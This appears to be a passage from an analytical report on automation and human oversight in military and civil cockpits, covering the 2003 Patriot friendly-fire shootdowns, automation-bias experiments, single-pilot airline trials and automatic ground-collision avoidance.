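On 2 April, the Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. In Hawley's account, the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but had forgotten or did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

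The missile switched on its seeker as it approached the place where the target should have been. It found and destroyed a single-seat Navy F/A-18C near Karbala. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was 30, CBS News reported.

According to the official summary of the investigation, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all identified the same hostile missile, the second battery only seconds after the first. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. The summary does not mention the misunderstanding that Hawley describes, and the article gives no decision time.

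The crews could still have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley writes that an Army board thought there was enough evidence to abort and recommended reprimanding the officer. Hawley considered this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. US Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Why approval stopped being a check

A person's approval is an independent check only if it draws on evidence that the software has not already used. The Tornado's failure to reply was one of the reasons the software classified it as a missile, so a crew that took the missing reply as confirmation was counting the same evidence twice. In the F/A-18's case, three groups of people agreed, but all of them relied on Patriot's radars and software.

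Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. US crews fired at only 11 targets, so 18 percent of their engagements hit friendly aircraft. If the software alone made one such mistake per 20,500 sorties, a person with separate evidence who caught nine mistakes out of ten would cut the rate to one in 205,000. The rate would not change if that person saw only the software's symbol and approved it.

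Time pressure makes the second outcome more likely, because looking for separate evidence takes the longest. Training can have the same effect. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the officers' situation-awareness skills had atrophied because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years. Here the out-of-the-loop problem developed slowly. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

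Hawley's 2007 report identified automation bias among the operators but traced it to earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. *Machine Failing* reports that the developers did not correct this and that operators' training did not cover it. It also argues that more experienced crews would probably not have done much better, since they too would have had little time or information with which to overrule the system.

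The Army proposed a larger team as the remedy. Hawley reported that the Army had implicitly accepted that "two people inside a van" were no longer enough, and that it tested a new coordination centre to make firing decisions. But in the 2006 trials, mistakes like those of 2003 were still far too frequent, partly because the crews were poorly trained. More people help only if they bring new information or have time to question what they see. Two batteries and a command centre were in agreement when the F/A-18 was shot down.

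### How far this applies to a cockpit

A fighter pilot with an AI assistant would share two of the Patriot crew's problems. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, and software will already have combined and labelled the evidence. If an F-35's sensor fusion wrongly combined signals from different objects into one track, it could mislead the pilot as the missile symbol misled the Patriot crew.

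A pilot has some ways of identifying an aircraft that a Patriot battery lacks. At close range, the pilot may be able to see it. At longer range, the pilot can point another sensor at it, query it or ask the rest of the formation. The pilot can also turn away to gain time, while a battery has to stay where it is. But a lone pilot has to do all of this while flying, and in combat beyond visual range cannot make the most direct check, which is to look at the other aircraft.

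Being in danger doesn't clearly make a pilot a better judge. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired because it also thought it was about to be hit. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot believed the battery was an enemy system. Nobody was hurt. The pilot's mistake came from the same fear of an incoming missile, but Patriot's software didn't make the decision to fire.

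The Tornado shootdown also shows a limit to what a second crew member can do. The navigator had checked the identification switches at the right times, but some power failures did not show in the cockpit, so neither man knew the equipment had failed. The senior RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a warning for every type of failure and a check with a controller after take-off, which would help a single pilot as much as a crew of two.

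### The case for automatic defence

Slower decisions can also kill people by letting a missile through. In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The case shows how deadly a missed missile can be, but the cause was a timing error in the software rather than a hesitant operator, so it is not evidence of how much risk comes from waiting for a person's approval.

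Patriot's record against missiles in 2003 is better evidence for automation. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because they were heading for places the crews did not need to defend.

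After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force required its own approval for every Patriot launch. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can request approval. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Hawley still favours automatic operation against a saturation attack, when too many missiles arrive at once for people to handle each one.

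People working without such software also shoot at their own side. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 battle in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gunners all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised fire, and his unit wounded two fellow Rangers. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have prevented this, but he still wants a person to make the decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the sky, where there is less clutter than on a city street. The Patriot shootdowns weaken the case for that exception, because the airspace over Iraq and Kuwait was full of friendly aircraft that the software had to tell apart from missiles.

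This supports automating defence against ballistic missiles for the sake of speed, because waiting for a person can make failure certain. It gives much less support to automating a fighter's attacks on other aircraft, because most of the aircraft nearby may be friendly and a few more seconds may reveal what they are.

### Current rules on human judgment

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last known to have been revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) explains that the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human action and that it makes senior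 officials responsible for reviewing such weapons.

The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Software may still find, identify and rank the targets and advise when to fire. An AI assistant that prepares a missile for the pilot's approval would normally be in this category. The directive also exempts from senior review some supervised automatic defences that protect crewed bases or vehicles from attacks that leave little time to respond. That exemption fits Patriot's use against ballistic missiles and could cover an aircraft's defences against incoming missiles.

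On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, so a newer text may already have replaced the 2023 version. The order aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to a quotation published by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed revision could shorten testing and limit human judgment. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data and selects targets. Under such a definition, a cockpit assistant might need a weapon review even if the pilot always did the firing.

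Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement need not include supervision at the moment of firing. The policy gives the example of a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to respond faster than a person can.

No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. A group of government experts first met there in 2017, and countries have long disagreed about whether any new rules should be legally binding.

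Neither the 2023 directive, the British policy, nor any treaty sets a minimum crew size. A lone pilot can formally meet a requirement for human involvement by pressing a button to approve a target, even without the time or evidence to reject it.

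## How pilots rely on, monitor and take over from an assistant

In 2025 the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested whether 24 Army pilots worked better when they chose to hand a task to software or when the software took it from them. The experiment, described in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), also compared software that displayed the reasons for its actions with software that did not. Designers of cockpit assistants have to make both choices.

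### Taking a task by consent or by force

The pilots had flown about 2,600 hours on average, but in the experiment they did four tasks at once at a desktop computer. They pressed a button when a light came on, retuned a radio when they heard their callsign, used a joystick to keep a moving circle over a target, and ran pumps to keep two fuel tanks near a set level.

A program estimated each pilot's workload from the tasks on the screen, using a model of how much those tasks interfere with each other. It did not measure the pilot's state, so two pilots in the same situation got the same estimate. When the estimate rose above a limit, the program picked the task whose removal would help most. In the voluntary sessions, a switch turned red to suggest handing that task over, and the pilot could ignore it. In the forced sessions, the program took the task, and the pilot could neither refuse nor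 take it back. When the estimate fell too low, the program suggested returning tasks to the pilot in the voluntary sessions and returned them automatically in the forced ones.

In half the sessions, a panel showed the workload estimate and its limits and let the pilot adjust some of the program's settings. Pilots flew all four combinations for 10 minutes each, in varying order. The automation was deliberately imperfect, scoring about 80 percent on most tasks, similar to a novice or slightly better.

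| Average result | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Radio score (0–100) | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Noticing the current state (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Understanding it (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projecting what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Time spent watching the fuel task while software ran it | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

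The three awareness scores come from questions that the pilots answered while the screen was blank.

Giving pilots the choice had clear benefits. The average radio score was 69 in the voluntary sessions and 44 in the forced ones, perhaps because a forced change could interrupt a pilot halfway through tuning. Understanding was also better in the voluntary sessions, at 0.84 compared with 0.64. Part of that gain may be memory, since one of the questions was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and pilots who had chosen those tasks themselves would find it easier to answer. Pilots given the choice were slightly worse at noticing the current state of the screen.

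Giving pilots a choice about using the software made no significant difference to their self-rated workload or to the trust they reported in a questionnaire. But when they had the choice, they spent about half as much time watching the fuel task while the software ran it. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-placed trust. It could equally be complacency, because the software was far from perfect and the study did not measure how many of its mistakes the pilots noticed.

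Vogl and colleagues also conclude that the panel increased workload and reduced situation awareness, and they recommend hiding such explanations in busy phases of flight. Their averages only partly support these conclusions. For situation awareness, understanding was a little lower with the panel, but projection was much higher. The workload conclusion depends mainly on two performance scores, for watching the lights and for multitasking, and both were better with the panel. The researchers had reversed the sign of these scores so that a higher number meant more workload, and may have misread them afterwards.

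Their advice that the assistant should ask for the pilot's consent except in emergencies has better support. Asking for consent conflicts with the speed argument because a pilot needs time to consider a suggestion, but the report gives no response times. The software never failed suddenly during the experiment, so the results show how pilots cope with planned handovers but not with a breakdown.

### An emergency assistant in a Learjet

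Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have tested an iPad assistant in a real aircraft. It helps a pilot diagnose a fault, such as an unexplained warning light, without leafing through manuals. The pilot asks a question, the assistant searches the manuals for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to write an answer within seconds. The developers say they worked extensively to reduce invented answers.

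The team first used a moving simulator at Stanford to stage failures too dangerous to attempt in flight. Then 24 pilots from the school flew a Learjet 25, a small business jet, through two scenarios, one with the assistant and one without. The team wanted to measure the pilots' workload, decision-making and ability to diagnose faults that were hard to interpret. It was still analysing the results in January 2026, according to Cassidy Beach in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*.

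The flights therefore show that pilots can use such an assistant in the air, but they do not yet show that it helps them. A fair comparison will also depend on whether the two scenarios were equally hard and whether some pilots flew with the assistant first, since practice alone could improve the second flight.

*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested AI agents that carried out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. The agents sometimes left out steps, and sometimes applied general flying knowledge where the aircraft required something different. The second kind of mistake is hard for a pilot to catch because the procedure would be plausible for another aircraft.

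### A checklist guide that reads brain activity

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveCoPilot*, went further than the Army by measuring the pilot's brain activity. Their assistant guides a pilot through part of the preflight checklist of a Black Hawk helicopter in virtual reality. Sensors on the forehead use near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the front of the brain. From these readings, a classifier labels the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, overloaded or about right. A language model then chooses whether to help with text, speech or a translucent hand that points to the next switch, and how much detail to give. It gives overloaded pilots short, mostly visual cues and underloaded pilots more information.

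Eight licensed pilots took part, but only one flew Black Hawks, and some of the brain data from two of the pilots was unusable. Each pilot went through nine procedures three times: once with only the checklist and error alerts, once with randomly chosen cues, and once with the adaptive assistant.

| Measure | Adaptive assistant compared with checklist | Adaptive assistant compared with random cues |
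|---|---|---|
| Working memory load about right | More often | More often |
| Attention load about right | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Perception load about right | More often | Less often |
| Errors | More | No significant difference |
| Completion time | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The pilots made about 55 percent more errors with the assistant than with the checklist alone. Wen and colleagues suggest that guidance may have made the pilots complacent, while the checklist forced them to concentrate. Their summary reports shorter completion times, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

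The brain results are also less certain than their very small margins of error imply. The classifier produced ten readings a second, and thousands of readings from the same few people are not independent. Even if the results are right, the pilots made more mistakes while the assistant brought their measured load closer to the ideal. This is a good reason to follow *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making* (Roth, Klein and colleagues, 2022), which recommends testing aids for Army pilots with several kinds of measure at once, in realistic scenarios that include unusual and difficult cases.

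### When monitoring becomes the main task

In *Using Modeling to Predict the Effects of Automation on MEDEVAC Pilot Cognitive Workload* (2022), Abreu, Girton and three other Army officers at the Naval Postgraduate School estimated how much radio work an assistant would save. They built a computer model of a pilot and copilot flying a Black Hawk on a medical evacuation. Like the Army's count of the 1980s, the model scored each task's demands on sight, hearing, thought and movement. The scores came from interviews with six pilots. The model covered only the easiest phase, between take-off and landing, and the team ran it 50 times to vary which tasks coincided.

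The team then automated six communication tasks: monitoring the radios for each crew member, adjusting the volume, entering a channel, selecting a channel and sending a digital message. For each task they gave to software, they gave someone the new task of monitoring it.

| Overloads in 50 simulated flights | Before automation | After automation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 622 | 274 | 56% |
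| Copilot | 1,240 | 1,061 | 14% |
| Both | 1,862 | 1,335 | 28% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from automating the radio monitoring and the volume control. Automating small or rare tasks, such as entering a channel, saved almost no effort because monitoring the software took about as much effort as doing the task. Monitoring the software also became the most frequent contributor to the pilot's remaining overloads.

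Conversation between crew members was another frequent contributor, which gives the speed argument some support. But Abreu and colleagues didn't try to change it because they considered it essential to safety. One pilot told them that a silence of more than 10 to 15 seconds means a crew isn't communicating enough.

The model also gives a rough idea of the work a lone pilot would take on. After automation, the copilot still had 1,061 overloads, nearly four times as many as the pilot. A lone pilot would not have to talk with a copilot, but most of the copilot's other work would fall to the pilot or to much more capable software. These figures are predictions based on six people's estimates, which varied more than the team had expected, and nobody has checked them in flight.

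### Better routine work, worse recovery

Designers have known for decades that automation can help people with routine work but leave them less able to cope when it fails. By 2014 psychologists had pooled 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated the correlation between the amount of automation and each result. A correlation of 1 means that the result always rose with more automation, and −1 means that it always fell.

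| Result | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. Workload was lower with more automation in six experiments, higher in two and unrelated to automation in four. Most participants were students.

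The kind of work the software did mattered more than the amount. The researchers separately analysed six experiments comparing software that only analyses information with software that also recommends or chooses an action. In a cockpit, the first kind might mark a missile site on the map, while the second might tell the pilot to turn left. The correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 in these experiments, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. The second figure seems to come from only two experiments, so its size is uncertain. The likely explanation is that people who choose an action themselves have to understand the situation first, which helps them when they suddenly have to take over.

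The loss after a failure was therefore greatest with the kind of software needed for speed, rather than with the filtering meant to reduce overload.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment closer to air combat, in which a computer found and identified targets. People responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they kept control of weapon release than when the computer did everything. The researchers recommended that pilots keep that control for performance reasons, rather than legal or ethical ones.

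Later work has made the general rule less certain. Kaber was concerned that individual experiments show inconsistent trends. In reply, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that experimental data can predict how people will perform in complex systems. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe similarly mixed findings on partly self-driving cars. Some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road, and others did not. Findings also differ on whether such cars change the driver's mental workload.

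Training and experience do not remove automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the cockpits of Airbus and Boeing airliners and finds that interface design can contribute to this bias even in highly trained pilots. It does not find either company's approach better in every respect.

### Missing what the software misses

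Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, measured automation bias in a set of experiments for NASA. In the first, described in *Automation*, 80 students flew a simple simulator in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and reported when they passed points on a map. Half had an aid that told them when an event needed a response. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always right.

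Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about two times in three, although the correct information was on the screen. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 without the aid. An air force that looked only at the total would correctly conclude that the aid helped, but it would overlook that the aid made students much worse at catching unannounced events, and missing one of these in combat could be fatal.

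### Why rare errors are hard to catch

An assistant that is nearly always right gives its pilot little practice at catching mistakes. Suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and the pilot reliably checks a random one in ten against separate evidence. The pilot can expect to catch one of the wrong recommendations and accept the other nine.

The pilot would also have little reason to check more often, because the checks would probably seem like a waste of time. After 50 checks spread over 500 recommendations, the chance of having found no error is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61 percent. By then the pilot has probably accepted four or five wrong recommendations.

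A less accurate assistant could even result in fewer missed errors. If it is right 90 times in 100, it makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations. A pilot who finds an error in every ten checks may decide to check nearly everything. If the pilot checks 95 percent of the recommendations, five errors pass, compared with nine for the more accurate assistant. This doesn't make the less accurate assistant the better choice, because checking 950 recommendations at four seconds each takes more than an hour, which the pilot needs for other tasks.

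A second person can provide some of that time. The table returns to the assistant that makes 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations.

| Who checks | Errors caught | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone checks 10% | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Pilot and second person each check 10%, independently | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| Pilot checks 10% and second person checks 50%, independently | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| As above, but both use a display that repeats 8 of the 10 errors | 1.1 | 8.9 |

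In the second row, an error passes only if neither person checks it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of the time. The gain is small because both people still skip most recommendations. The gain is large in the third row, where the second person has time to check half of them, so only 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent, of the errors pass.

In the last row the crew does just as much checking, but eight of the errors come from bad data that also appears on the display. If the software has merged two aircraft into one track, both crew members see one aircraft however often they look. They can catch only the other two errors, and they miss 45 percent of those, so 8.9 errors pass in total, almost as many as a lone pilot with separate evidence would let through. The Patriot crews of 2003 had the same problem when several people relied on the same radars and software.

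People may also check less because they have a partner. Skitka tested this with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Both members of each pair had to monitor the simulator while one flew it and the other did multiplication problems. Pairs were about as likely as individuals to miss what the aid missed and to follow it when it was wrong, with no significant difference between them. A parallel study at NASA found the same errors in pairs of pilots, but it had no lone pilots for comparison.

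Telling students to verify every instruction did not help significantly, and neither did the word "Verify" on the screen. Explaining automation bias to them beforehand cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not help them notice events the aid missed.

A separate program that uses a different sensor could do the independent check instead of a person. It would compare every recommendation with its own data and alert the pilot only when the two conflict. The pilot would still have to decide which program to believe, however, and two programs that share a sensor or were trained on the same examples might make the same mistake.

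## Airline trials with one pilot at the controls, and what happens when that pilot fails

Civil researchers have compared one pilot with two in a modern cockpit, using the same simulator, route and equipment failures for both. Armed forces have published little comparable work since the Army's SPACES flights of the 1980s. According to *Single-pilot airline operations*, most major aircraft manufacturers and avionics suppliers have been working on single-pilot aircraft, so regulators need to know whether such aircraft would be safe.

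An airliner's second pilot shares the flying, the radio and the checklists, but has no targets to find or missiles to watch for. Airline trials can therefore show what a second person adds when the equipment or the other pilot fails, but not whether one person could both fly a fighter and run its sensors and weapons.

### NASA's failures in a Boeing 737

The most useful comparison is an experiment by NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, which Randall Bailey and four colleagues reported in 2017. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) summarises their report. Thirty-six pilots from five airlines formed 18 crews and flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque, with a live air traffic controller on the radio.

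The pilots flew in three arrangements. In the first, both pilots worked throughout. In the second, one of them rested behind a device that blocked out the sights and sounds of the cockpit, and came back when the other asked for help. In the third, one pilot flew alone. The cockpit contained no new technology, so the lone pilot had an ordinary airliner's autopilot and warning lights but no AI assistant. The experiment shows how much work an assistant would have to do, but it did not test whether an assistant could do that work.

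On normal flights, errors depended mainly on workload. When workload passed a certain level, pilots dropped tasks and then made mistakes or left things out. Pilots who flew with a colleague rated the safety of normal flights as completely acceptable or close to it, while those who flew alone rated it unacceptable, even though nothing had gone wrong. Bailey's team thought the pilots might have been considering what would happen if something failed. Airline pilots also have an interest in keeping two pilots in the cockpit, which may have influenced their ratings.

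The team then introduced six kinds of failure. Two of the published analyses concern the electrical system, and both compare six flights in each crew arrangement. In the milder failure, the shaft that drives one of the generators breaks. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues report in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure* that many warning lights came on at once and the pilots had to work out which checklist mattered most. Three of the six two-pilot crews chose the right one first, compared with one of the six lone pilots. Another lone pilot was so busy flying, talking to the controller and dealing with the failure that he ran no checklist.

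This is weak evidence because there were so few flights. Even if crew size made no difference, two-pilot crews would do at least this much better by chance more than a quarter of the time.

In the harsher failure, both generators stopped and the autopilot stopped with them. The pilots had to fly by hand and land at night on a battery that might last only 30 minutes. Pilots rated their workload on NASA's Task Load Index and the safety of the flight on a scale from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable).

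| Average rating by the pilot flying | Alone | With a second pilot, present or resting at first |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, broken drive shaft (0–100) | 67 | 42–47 |
| Workload, both generators lost (0–100) | 74 | 64–65 |
| Safety, broken drive shaft (1–7) | 4.5 | 1.8–3.3 |
| Safety, both generators lost (1–7) | 4.8 | 2.5–3.0 |

On normal flights with two pilots, workload averaged 36 and the safety rating averaged 1.3. In both failures, safety ratings differed by a statistically significant amount between the arrangements, but workload did not. When Bailey's team analyzed the failures together, they found a significant increase in workload for lone pilots. NASA's researchers called the lone pilots' safety ratings unacceptable, although 4.5 and 4.8 are only a little past the middle of the scale.

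Every pilot landed, but some only just managed it after losing both generators. One pilot flying alone forgot to extend the flaps, touched down at 200 knots and ran off the side of the runway before steering back on. A crew whose second pilot had been resting landed harder than the aircraft's design limit and also left the runway. All the two-pilot crews lost cabin pressure, and only one pilot, who was flying alone, kept it.

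### Faster decisions and worse airports

The generator failure is also a small test of the speed argument, because the crew had to choose quickly where to land. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*, found that lone pilots decided soonest. All six turned back to Denver, and none looked for better weather. The cloud base at Denver was at 500 feet, with thunderstorms nearby.

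Two-pilot crews took longer, but half of them asked the controller about the weather and went to Grand Junction, where the cloud base was 10,000 feet, so they could see the runway from far away instead of following instruments almost to the ground. None of the other crews found this airport. The advantage of two pilots may be larger than this, because in two early flights the controller failed to mention Grand Junction when asked.

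Working alone saved time, as expected from the speed argument, but the pilots seem to have done it by skipping the search for alternatives. An assistant that listed every airport within range and its weather might have helped a lone pilot decide both quickly and well. It would also have helped a crew of two.

A second pilot could also help from the ground. In *Status and Prospect of Human Factors Engineering Research on Single Pilot Operations*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2021) reviewed dozens of civil studies and found that they broadly agreed that most pilots can accept the workload of flying alone on a normal flight, but that it rises markedly in an emergency. For this reason, many researchers had given up on designs without ground support. In one experiment they describe, pilots working from separate locations performed about as well as pilots sitting together, but disliked being apart.

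This is encouraging for the "virtual back-seater" that BAE Systems' engineers have suggested for a fighter. But an airliner can normally count on its radio link, while an enemy will try to jam a fighter's, so the pilot could lose the colleague on the ground when the workload is highest.

### What EASA could not resolve

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of a more modest proposal from manufacturers, in which one pilot could fly the cruise alone for two to two and a half hours on long flights while the other sleeps. EASA rules require two pilots in any jet airliner, and the study examined whether the proposed arrangement would be as safe as having both in the cockpit.

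*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concludes that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for airliners with one pilot at the controls. The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. Their conclusion does not establish that the proposal is dangerous, because the study took today's cockpits as its reference and the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot.

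Pilots who flew the cruise alone rated their workload as comfortable or lower, and said they were bored. In the A320 experiment, 80 percent of the crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. But workload could become high when something complicated failed. During a medical emergency, pilots who called their colleague back early had an easier time than those who waited.

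The study left five hazards unresolved:

- **Incapacity.** A pilot can collapse, or become confused without anyone noticing at first. Medical checks cannot predict more than half of all cases.
- **Fatigue.** A pilot with nobody to talk to may become drowsy. Visits from the cabin crew help, but may come too late.
- **Sleep inertia.** People think less clearly after waking, for up to 35 minutes according to earlier research. The simulator crews showed no measurable loss of performance, but there were few of them, and they found it hard to work as a team again.
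- **Cross-checking.** With one pilot in the cockpit, nobody else can catch a mistake. In the A350 experiment a lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion and corrected it only after the second pilot came back and they reviewed the decision together.
- **Breaks.** Healthy pilots go to the toilet a little more than every two hours on average, and a pilot alone at the controls cannot leave the seat.

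Rutten and colleagues expected that software could cross-check some predictable tasks, such as entering a route, but not every decision. Pilots who check their own work are likely to repeat the assumption that caused the mistake.

EASA has since shifted its rulemaking towards a "Smart Cockpit", with systems that reduce workload and monitor the pilots' alertness. It wants airlines to use this equipment with two pilots first, and will consider smaller crews only if data from those flights show a safety benefit. In January 2025 the agency had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). EASA's account of the project still gave the same position in June 2026.

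IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, argues that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. It made this claim in a paper for the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation body. The claim is stronger than the evidence supports. EASA's study found that nobody has yet shown how automation could do this, which leaves open whether better automation could.

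### Noticing that a pilot has failed

Software must detect that a pilot is incapacitated before it can take over. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 simulation in which one pilot pretended to be subtly unwell. The other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of a minute and a half. Rutten's team used this average as the standard for an automatic monitor, and found no equipment that could detect incapacity as well as a second pilot.

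A copilot notices sweating, a change in skin colour, closing eyes or a control input that makes no sense, and can ask the pilot whether something is wrong. Cameras and heart monitors each pick up only some of these signs. A program that looks for strange inputs is slow to detect an incapacitated pilot during the cruise, because even a healthy pilot may touch nothing for a long time.

Detecting that the pilot has failed would be easier in some ways in a fighter. The pilot already wears a helmet and an oxygen mask that could hold sensors, and moves the controls almost constantly in combat, so a pause would stand out sooner. But there is much less time to respond. At 250 metres per second, a fighter covers about 22 kilometres in a minute and a half, and in a dive it would hit the ground long before that.

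A false alarm is also dangerous. If the monitor wrongly detects that a healthy pilot has passed out during a fight, the software takes over from the person who best understands what is happening. Wounds make it harder to judge when the software should take over, because an injured pilot may be able to choose a target but not to land, or the reverse.

### Hazards that are greater in combat

Fighter pilots, unlike airline pilots, risk losing consciousness in hard turns. Forces of up to nine times gravity drain blood from the head towards the legs, and a pilot can black out despite a pressure suit and training. The blackout typically lasts about 12 seconds, and a similar period of confusion follows. In those 24 seconds, an aircraft descending at 125 metres per second loses 3,000 metres.

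A second crew member experiences the same forces and may also black out, particularly if the pilot turns without warning. The pilot can brace before turning, but a crew member looking down at a sensor screen may not.

Spatial disorientation is more common in fighters than in airliners, because fighters manoeuvre harder, often at night or in cloud. The balance organs of the inner ear adapt to a steady turn, so a pilot can feel level while the aircraft is banking steeply towards the ground. In April 2019 a Japanese F-35A dived into the Pacific at night, and Japan's air force concluded that the pilot had probably become disoriented without realising it. A second person watching the instruments, or a simple warning system, might have alerted the pilot.

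A second crew member offers the clearest benefit when the pilot is wounded, provided that person can fly the aircraft. In the Army's modelling in the 1980s, its two-seat helicopter had better odds of survival for this reason. Some combat aircraft, however, have no flight controls in the back seat, so the second crew member can talk to an injured pilot but not fly the aircraft home.

Other hazards matter less in a combat aircraft than in an airliner, because the crew can eject and there are no passengers. In many two-seaters, one person can eject both crew members and so save an unconscious colleague, but a pilot who blacks out while flying alone cannot pull the ejection handle. Sleep inertia hardly arises in a single-seat fighter, because there is no second pilot to wake, but it matters in a long-range bomber such as the B-21. Fighter pilots on long flights already use bags or absorbent pads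 instead of a toilet, which is awkward and distracting.

Armed forces also accept risks that an airline regulator would not. It is reasonable to require a passenger flight with one pilot to be as safe as a flight with two, but air forces already fly many single-seaters, even though the US Navy recorded higher accident rates in its older ones. They must decide whether the savings in weight, money and people justify the extra losses. EASA's conclusion doesn't resolve that tradeoff, although its list of hazards still applies.

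### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Automatic ground-collision avoidance already deals with both blackouts and disorientation in single-pilot aircraft. The US Air Force began using it on the F-16 in 2014, and the F-35 started to receive it in 2019. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited it with saving at least ten F-16s and their pilots.

In 2016, a student passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 rolled over and dived. The instructor, who was flying another aircraft, radioed the student to recover. The jet's software rolled it upright and pulled it out of the dive as the student was regaining consciousness.

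The system uses the aircraft's position, speed and attitude together with a stored map of the terrain. Many times a second it works through the same steps:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the software rolled it upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity, starting now.
2. It compares this path with the highest ground nearby, and adds a margin for errors in the map and the aircraft's position.
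3. If the escape path clears the ground, it does nothing.
4. If the path is about to touch the margin, it takes control and flies the escape.
5. Once the aircraft is clear, it gives control back.

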